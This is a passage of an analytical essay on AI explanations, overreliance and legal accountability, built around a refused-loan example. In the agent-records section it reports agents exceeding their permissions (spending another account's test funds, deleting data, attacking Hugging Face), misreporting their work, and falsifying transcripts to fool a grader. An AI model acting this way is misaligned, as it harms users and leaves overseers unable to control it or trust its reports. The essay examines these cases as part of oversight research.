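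*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to testing the proposal itself. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) The researchers recruited 306 people online and showed each of them ten loan applications, with eleven facts about each, such as income and credit history. Participants first decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw a predictive model's verdict and could change their minds. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right about seven of the ten, and paid a small bonus for every correct decision.

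The first of five groups saw only the model's verdict. The second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and the smallest change that would reverse the verdict. The third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, by choosing questions from buttons and menus. The fourth used a version of the chatbot that steered people back to the three facts they had relied on in their first decision. The fifth could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and described the results.

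To measure self-reliance, the researchers took the cases where a participant was right at first and the model was wrong, and calculated the share in which the participant kept their answer. They also measured how often participants who were wrong at first switched when the model was right.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model | Held firm when right | Switched when wrong | Decisions correct |
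|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 74% | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Steering chatbot | 85% | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Language-model agent | 89% | 11% | 48% | 63% |

On these figures, if 100 people each judged an application correctly and then learned that the model disagreed, about 57 would keep their answer if they saw only the verdict, but only 11 would if they could also question the language-model agent.

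Every kind of explanation made people significantly less likely to hold firm. The agent reduced that likelihood significantly more than the dashboard did, but the scripted chatbot did not. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from having any explanation at all, and free conversation may have added to it.

Accuracy hardly changed, because the explanations also helped people give up wrong answers. Someone who copied the model every time would have got 70% right, more than any group did. But people with explanations were less likely to challenge the model's three wrong verdicts. A bank that cared only about its average accuracy might not mind such deference, but accountability depends on someone making those challenges.

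The exact figures are tentative. Each participant saw only three wrong verdicts and so had at most three chances to resist one. The researchers added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan. Its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those who saw only the verdict, so some may simply have been tired.

### Feeling that one understands

He and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that conversation would give people a better understanding of the model than the dashboard, although their abstract claims that it did. Participants' ratings of their own understanding didn't differ significantly between the interfaces. The researchers also compared the three facts each participant considered most important with the SHAP ranking. The language-model group's choices matched the ranking significantly worse than those of the other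 groups with explanations, even though its members had looked at SHAP scores more often than either chatbot group.

The abstract also claims higher trust, but the evidence for this is mixed. On one of three trust scales, which measured how understandable and predictable people found the system, the dashboard and both chatbots scored higher than the verdict alone. But neither chatbot differed significantly from the dashboard. The language-model group tended to report less trust than the other groups given explanations, though not significantly less, yet it gave up right answers most often. A bank therefore couldn't rely on its officers' reported trust in a system to judge whether they defer to it too much.

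He and his colleagues suspect that the cause is the illusion of explanatory depth: people tend to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the 2002 experiments in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

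One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An officer who is good at getting answers from a chat window might similarly feel that they understand the model behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

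The loan experiment doesn't show that this happened, because the researchers inferred the illusion without measuring it. They didn't ask participants to explain how the model worked and then rate their understanding again. They did find that people who felt they understood the important facts were less likely to hold firm when they were right (a correlation of −0.29). But the correlation was almost the same, −0.30, for people whose choice of important facts matched the SHAP ranking. If false understanding were the main problem, real understanding should have offered some protection. Matching a ranking shows only limited understanding, however, so this doesn't rule out the illusion.

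Other causes are possible. Some participants asked the agent for its opinion, with questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If the agent repeated the model's verdict, they may have taken its answer as a second opinion.

A study by Chromik and colleagues, summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), gives more direct evidence of the illusion. After reading explanations of a model, people felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Letting people explore the model may not be enough to prevent this. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) points out that interactive explanations offer more information but don't guarantee understanding, and that people are especially likely to misinterpret an explanation when they can't easily see what it leaves out.

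### When a language model defends a wrong answer

The loan participants judged a separate predictive model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people judging a language model's answers. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer, so they recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

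Five groups of 25 people saw R1's answers. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one of the following: R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two after R1 had answered. The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

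| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

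Palod and colleagues write that chains of thought and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But in their own table, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by much more.

Arguments for and against worked best on most measures. They helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The summary did too, to a lesser extent, although the researchers say only arguments for and against did both. The differences are small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54% and 47% is about seven judgements, and the main results include no significance tests. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

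More worryingly, participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but said this of only 56.5% of the chains of thought. The one-sided arguments had the least connection to the AI's reasoning, because they came from another model that had played no part in the answer. A chain of thought may not be faithful, but it at least came from the model that gave the answer, before it answered.

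An officer would make the same kind of mistake by accepting the bank's cap on loans as the reason for a refusal that was really about renting. Whether participants found an explanation helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 67% of their judgements were correct.

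More persuasive explanations don't seem to help either. In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none.

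### Explanations that stop people asking

Accountability also depends on people wanting to ask a second question, and a good-sounding first answer can stop them from wanting to. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from an imaginary language model that was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

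Without sources, an explanation raised people's agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, but it also raised their agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources without an explanation did better, raising agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowering agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%.

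Participants could also write down a follow-up question. When a right answer came without an explanation or sources, 71% of them did so, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. For wrong answers, the figure fell from 65% to 28%. The explanations therefore satisfied people about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. If a bank's model produces a fluent reason with every refusal, the bank's officers may question the model less than they would without one.

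The participants never received replies to their questions, so this experiment can't show whether asking them would have helped. A smaller study by the same researchers suggests it might not have helped much. Sixteen people answered questions using ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again after seeing examples of follow-up prompts, including challenges such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 attempts they gave the same answer. The other three changed from wrong to right. Confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight, so it rose more often than answers improved.

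Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One response, for example, stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Still, if most people accept an answer whose explanation visibly contradicts it, an officer can't count on noticing a contradiction that emerges only after several rounds of questioning.

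Sources helped most when people opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the answer they were given was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. An officer who wants to know why a model refused a loan has no such source to open, because nobody has published the reason.

### The number of claims in a conversation

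Conversation also lets a language model make many more claims than a person can weigh. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues, in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade a stranger. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

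The advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

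Participants also rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI.

This is indirect evidence about explanations. The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, which a bank might not do, and persuading someone about a policy is different from persuading them about a loan. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but an officer may close the file the same afternoon, before they fade.

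### Whether experts would do better

Most participants in these experiments were lay people, and professionals may be harder to mislead. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that experts usually gain more from explanations. In one study it cites, people new to AI benefited less than experts but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

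Expertise could mean knowing about AI or knowing about the subject of the decision. In the loan experiment, 22.5% of participants had some background in machine learning. They were not detectably more or less likely than the others to keep their own answer when it was right, but they reported slightly more trust in the system.

Knowing the subject seems more useful. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who saw only the answers, those who said they knew the solution immediately judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had no idea how to solve the problem. Explanations didn't clearly add to this advantage. Among participants who saw arguments for and against, those who said they knew the solution were right only 62% of the time, though that figure is based on very few judgements.

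But a loan officer can know a lot about lending without knowing which facts the model used. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices, so even an experienced officer may wrongly think they know. The case for experts would be much stronger if someone repeated the loan experiment with working loan officers and included refusals whose stated reasons were false.

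### Getting people to think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into two kinds. Some are meant to help people understand the system and how reliable it is, usually through explanations. Others are meant to get people to consider the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think about its advice before accepting it. The paper cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance.

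An obvious safeguard is to make people decide for themselves before they see the advice. Everyone in the loan experiment did this, and most of those given explanations still abandoned right answers. Deciding first clearly wasn't enough, but the experiment can't show whether it helped, because every group did it.

Miller, whose review of research on explanation supplied much of the case for dialogue, has proposed that an AI should give people evidence for and against their own decisions. The steering chatbot drew on this proposal. Participants who used it held firm 26% of the time, not significantly more than the 23% with the ordinary chatbot. The two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study did better, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Such arguments also address only whether a decision was right, not what led to it.

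People respond to plain statements about an answer's weaknesses. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of responses. In each pair, the researchers had deliberately made one response worse. Across 300 comparisons, the workers trusted the better response more in 84 cases. After seeing notes on the responses, such as a warning that one had no traceable origin, they did so in 165. But the notes were always true, because the researchers knew how they had produced each response. A bank could attach a similar warning to a model's explanation only if it already knew by some other means that the explanation was unreliable.

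General warnings avoid this problem but are less useful, because an officer who becomes suspicious of every explanation still doesn't know which refusals to reopen. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which simple disclaimers could be effective, while marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance but often took up people's time. Neither of these two measures reliably helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

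Asking users questions may work better than giving them more answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that prompting people to reason about a language model's answer helps them recognise flawed claims. It also notes that people tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate, even when these reduce overreliance. Many of the experts who asked for dialogue wanted to be spared effort, and people who tried TalkToModel liked how easy it was. A bank that chose the interface its officers preferred might therefore reject the one that helped them catch the model's mistakes.

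## Checking an answer against records and tests

An officer who can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is true needs evidence from outside the conversation. There are five main kinds.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | What the system did and when | Why it did so, and anything nobody logged |
| Saved model version and input | Which program made the decision, and from what information | The reason for the decision |
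| Reruns with one fact changed | Whether that fact makes a difference in this case | Facts that matter only in combination, or that nobody thinks to change |
| Statistics over many decisions | Whether the system tends to treat some people differently | Whether this affected a particular applicant |
| Examination of internal computation | Some of the steps that led to the answer | Most of the processing, with present methods |

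The bank needs a saved copy of the model to trust a rerun, although the copy doesn't reveal any reasons by itself. Suppliers update language models often, so a test next month might use a different model from the one that refused the loan. The bank also has to save the full input, including its instructions and any documents given to the model, because changing those can change the answer.

### Rerunning the refused application

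Suppose a language model refused a loan to someone who earns 40,000, rents a flat and wants to borrow 30,000, and gave the explanation "income too low for the amount". The officer first submits the same application 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model refuses it 19 times. The model's answers vary, so without this baseline the officer couldn't tell whether a later approval was due to a change in the application or to chance. The officer then raises only the income, to 80,000, and afterwards tries changing the applicant's home.

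| Application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Income 40,000, rents (original) | 19 |
| Income 80,000, rents | 18 |
| Income 40,000, owns a home | 4 |
| Income 80,000, owns a home | 1 |

Doubling the income reduced refusals from 95% to 90%. That is a difference of one run, which could easily be chance. Owning a home reduced refusals to 20%. The explanation was therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete, for this applicant and this range of incomes.

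Twenty runs can't show that income has no effect. The standard error of the 5-point difference is √(0.95 × 0.05/20 + 0.90 × 0.10/20), or about 8 points, so the higher income might reduce refusals by as much as 20 points. But the higher income clearly wouldn't have got this applicant the loan in most runs. If refusals had fallen from 19 to 2, the explanation would have passed the test, though renting might also have mattered, for example if the model required a higher income from people who rent.

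Holding the rest fixed is difficult. In Pratama and Tseng's credit-scoring system, the loan as a share of income is a separate input. If the officer doubled the income here, that share would have to be changed from 75% to 37.5%, or the application would be inconsistent. A language model might also find the old salary in a payslip or a note on the file. Other details can become implausible without contradicting anything. A cleaner who earns 80,000 is unusual, and the model might refuse the altered application for that reason.

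Rerunning one application can't show how many other people the bank's model refuses because they rent. The bank could compare its refusal rates for renters and homeowners, but renters may have less in savings, which would be a different reason to refuse them. A better test would be to run 500 past applications from renters twice, once unchanged and once with the applicant listed as a homeowner. If 60 refusals became approvals and only 5 approvals became refusals, renting almost certainly counts against applicants. The bank could then check how many of the explanations for those 60 original refusals mentioned renting. Any one of the 60 changes might still be random, so an applicant who wanted to know about their own refusal would need repeated runs of their own application.

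None of this shows how the model got from renting to a refusal. Researchers who can examine a model's internal computation sometimes find out more. For example, they traced how Claude added 36 and 59 and found that its own description of how it did so was wrong. But a bank that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually can't examine it this way. A lawyer writing in Mint calls this kind of examination slow and far from reliable, and doubts that it can keep up as models change.

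### When an agent's report and the record differ

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. When people ask an agent what it did, its answer includes claims about both events and reasons, and the claims about events are easier to check.

In July 2025 an entrepreneur was building a product with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted 1,206 records from his database and made up 4,000 users. He asked whether the data could be recovered, and the agent said it could not. This was false, according to *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay that draws on reporting by Fortune. An owner can check such a claim by trying to restore the data, without knowing how the agent works or whether it was lying or mistaken. But an owner who believes the claim might never try to restore the data.

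Huang points out that an accurate record can still miss what matters. A log might show that a user approved 47 steps but not where those steps would lead. Each step can look reasonable even when the combination does something the user never wanted.

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. In June 2026 a research model at OpenAI was working on a training task that involved publishing programs on a test version of the Ethereum network, which required a fee in tokens with no real value. OpenAI had given the model no funds and no permission to use anyone else's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. The model found an account it could open, spent the funds in it, and finished the task. Its final report stated that the work was done but left out where the funds had come from, so someone could have checked every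 claim in it without finding a mistake.

The chain of thought was more informative. It included the question of whether using the funds was ethical and the conclusion that they were "effectively abandoned". Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that OpenAI discovered this on September 25, almost exactly three months later, while reviewing the activity of older models.

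Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes the agent as hiding what it had done. That may be right, but the published excerpts show the agent deciding whether to spend the funds, not whether to mention them. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent may have seen no need to explain the spending because it had already justified it to itself. The record shows that the agent's report was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that the agent intended to deceive.

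OpenAI held both the agent's report and the chain of thought, so the public learned of the difference only when the company disclosed it. When someone else holds the records, a problem can come to light without the company's disclosure. In September 2026 outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a neglected German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode.

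### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack

The most thorough investigations of this kind concern a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

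On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the METR report after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI's report relied on security alerts, files the company had preserved, and a later review of reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of runs.

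METR also interviewed OpenAI researchers, nine of them in some depth, but it couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. There is no sign that anyone interviewed the agents afterwards. Interviews would probably have revealed little, because a fresh copy of a model doesn't remember what an earlier copy did and would have to read the transcripts to find out.

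The transcripts were too long for people to get through, so METR gave most of the analysis to a fresh copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second copy review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed any. A bank that used a language model to summarise its logs would need to check the summary as much as any other explanation.

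The investigators also had to find out how complete and accurate the records were. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts, and later calculated that they covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. After receiving a larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to a particular agent and 93 to the exact action that had produced them. A regulator could test a bank's records in a similar way, by choosing refusals at random and asking for the files behind them.

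Some of the records were false. Agents believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which they had succeeded. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which METR found the altered results. Whichever account is right, a system shouldn't be able to edit the records that people will use to judge it.

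Statistics helped explain the agents' behavior in a way that no single agent could have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so OpenAI concludes that very difficult tasks were a major reason agents looked for other methods. These figures are informative about the test but don't show why any particular agent joined the attack.

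OpenAI also ran something close to a rerun, using a new test it built to measure how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is good evidence that the setup affects behaviour, and a good reason for a bank to save its instructions along with each application. But the experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't say which models it tested.

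The biggest failure happened even though OpenAI had evidence of a problem. On June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue. Huo's *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* describes other incidents that OpenAI discovered only in its review after the attack. Outside researchers told Huo that the company could have caught such incidents much sooner with closer monitoring.

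### Chain of thought as a record

A chain of thought is better evidence than an answer to a later question because the model writes it before deciding, when it can still affect the decision. In the Hugging Face case, the chains of thought showed that many agents had recognised the attack was outside their task, which a log of actions couldn't show. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Very few agents considered alerting a person, and none did, so nobody would have learned from the agents' own reports that they had recognised the problem.

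Even so, the investigators drew different conclusions about motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts was the main motive for roughly 30%. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Since the investigators disagreed about motive even with the full chains of thought, a bank shouldn't expect a chain of thought to settle every dispute about a refusal.

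The experiments with planted cues showed that a chain of thought can leave out what changed the answer, so what it includes is better evidence than what it omits. If the model wrote "rents, so may be unstable" before refusing a loan, the bank has a strong reason to suspect that renting mattered, but it would learn very little from a chain of thought that never mentioned renting.

A model might also learn to tailor its chain of thought to whoever reads it. METR looked for signs that agents had manipulated their chains of thought to fool the grader and found none, although the same agents readily falsified their actions. METR suggests that it may have found none because OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their chains of thought. If a developer rewarded reasoning for looking acceptable, its models might start to manipulate their chains of thought.

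Many outsiders never see the full text. Henselmans and colleagues found that some companies encrypt the text or supply only a summary. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and METR had to paraphrase others.

### Whether to ask at all

The lawyer writing in Mint comes close to arguing that we should stop asking models for explanations. A model's computation is spread over billions of parameters, so an explanation of a few sentences leaves out most of it and, he says, is often whatever people want to hear. When many agents work together, asking one of them to explain the result is like studying a single bee to understand the hive. He would instead set rules that a system must never break, monitor it continuously, and let people step in when it crosses a limit. He accepts that explanations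 have some place, but thinks they will always be insufficient.

The Hugging Face investigations support much of this. The investigators used records to learn what had happened, and no single agent could have told them the whole story. But they still needed explanations, in the form of the agents' written reasoning, to establish what the agents had understood.

Monitoring also works only for harms that someone has anticipated. A bank that expects losses from bad loans might set a limit on them, but its model could refuse every applicant who rents without exceeding that limit. A refused applicant who asks why may be the first to suspect the problem.

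Asking a model to explain its decision can also show investigators where to look. In a credit model with seventeen inputs, there are 17 ways to change one input and 136 ways to change two. Testing each change 20 times, with one new value per input, would take 3,060 runs. Getting an explanation takes almost no effort, and investigators can use it to choose what to test first. In the prediction tests, one model predicted another's next decision better when given the other's stated reasons. People may too, which gives some reason to think that explanations are better than chance at showing where to start.

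In the test-currency case, someone could have asked how the agent paid the fees. OpenAI had provided no funds, so an honest answer would have revealed the problem, and a false answer would have had to name a source that someone could check. Even a refusal to answer would have drawn attention to the step the final report left out.

A false explanation can lead investigators away from the real reason for a decision. If the model falsely cites the bank's cap on loans as its reason, and the application does exceed the cap, an officer may confirm that it does and close the file. The reruns should therefore also test some facts the model didn't mention, starting with those the bank would least like it to use.

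## Who must answer in law

Suppose a bank reruns a refused application and finds that its model rejected the applicant for renting their flat, although the refusal letter gave their income as the reason. According to premise (5), a bad answer like this has consequences for someone able to put things right. Bovens's definition of accountability requires an obligation to answer and the possibility of consequences. A bank has little reason to accept either voluntarily, but several laws impose them.

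| Rule | Who answers to whom | What the answer must contain | If it is missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (European Union) | The organisation that controls the data, to the person the data describe | The procedure and principles it actually applied | An authority or court can order a proper explanation, and the person may claim compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 (European Union) | The organisation using the AI system, to the person its decision affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The article sets no penalty of its own |
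| Regulation B (United States) | The lender, to the refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | The lender is liable for breaking the law |
| Negligent misrepresentation (British Columbia) | A business, to its customer | No explanation, but it must take care that what it tells customers is accurate | Damages, if the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money |

These rules all require an organisation, not the model, to answer. They differ in which organisation that is and how much it has to explain.

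### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. There are exceptions when a contract needs such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

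In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's credit, had found that she wasn't creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

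The company lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had "equal weighting", which the Austrian court thought too little for her to understand the result. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the company had already done enough.

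CK challenged the city before another Austrian court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. This included the formula, the personal data that went into it, and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. The company would also have to supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

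The court had a particular reason to care about checking, because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused the contract on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it apparently didn't describe the calculation behind the refusal.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. It must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The company also couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If there really had been two different results, it had to explain how it reached the one behind the refusal.

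The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dialogue interfaces can do this by running the model again with different data. Language models that explain themselves seem less suited to the task, since they were poor at finding the smallest change that would reverse their own predictions.

The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. CK may therefore never see the formula, and the CJEU didn't say that she must receive enough to verify the explanation herself, which was the purpose of the expert's list.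 But an authority or court that sees the secret material can compare it with what the company told her.

### When a person signs the letter

If the bank's officer reads the model's result and then signs the refusal, the bank might argue that a person made the decision, so Article 22's rule on fully automated decisions doesn't apply.

An earlier ruling makes this harder to argue, at least if the bank buys its scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the judges treated a score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The company that calculated the score may then have the duty to explain. For example, the phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet had to answer her. The position is less clear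 if the bank runs its own model and the officer really weighs each case.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* avoids this difficulty because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system. Here that would be the bank, even if it had bought the model from someone else.

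Article 86 also requires different content. The bank must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer who refused the loan mainly because of the model's risk estimate would have to disclose this, but it is less certain that the officer would have to explain how the model arrived at the estimate. A bank could try to comply with an honest account of its own procedure and very little about the model.

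It is uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on Annex III systems. But both SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the package kept the August date for everything it didn't postpone.

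The answer therefore depends on which parts of the Act the package postponed. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the European Commission's original proposal, which delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so if the final text kept this wording, people have probably had the right under that article since August 2026.

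A bank could argue that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so no credit model will officially be high-risk until December 2027. The courts have had barely two months to consider this. Digital Policy Alert also lists a grace period for Article 26(11), which requires deployers to inform people about their use of high-risk systems. An applicant might therefore have a right to an explanation under the Act before the Act requires the bank to tell them that AI was involved. The GDPR separately requires disclosure of fully automated decisions.

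### American refusal notices

American law is more specific about loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to give applicants they refuse specific reasons. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets them. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to send its decision. A refusal must include the reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them.

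The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to include it in the letter.

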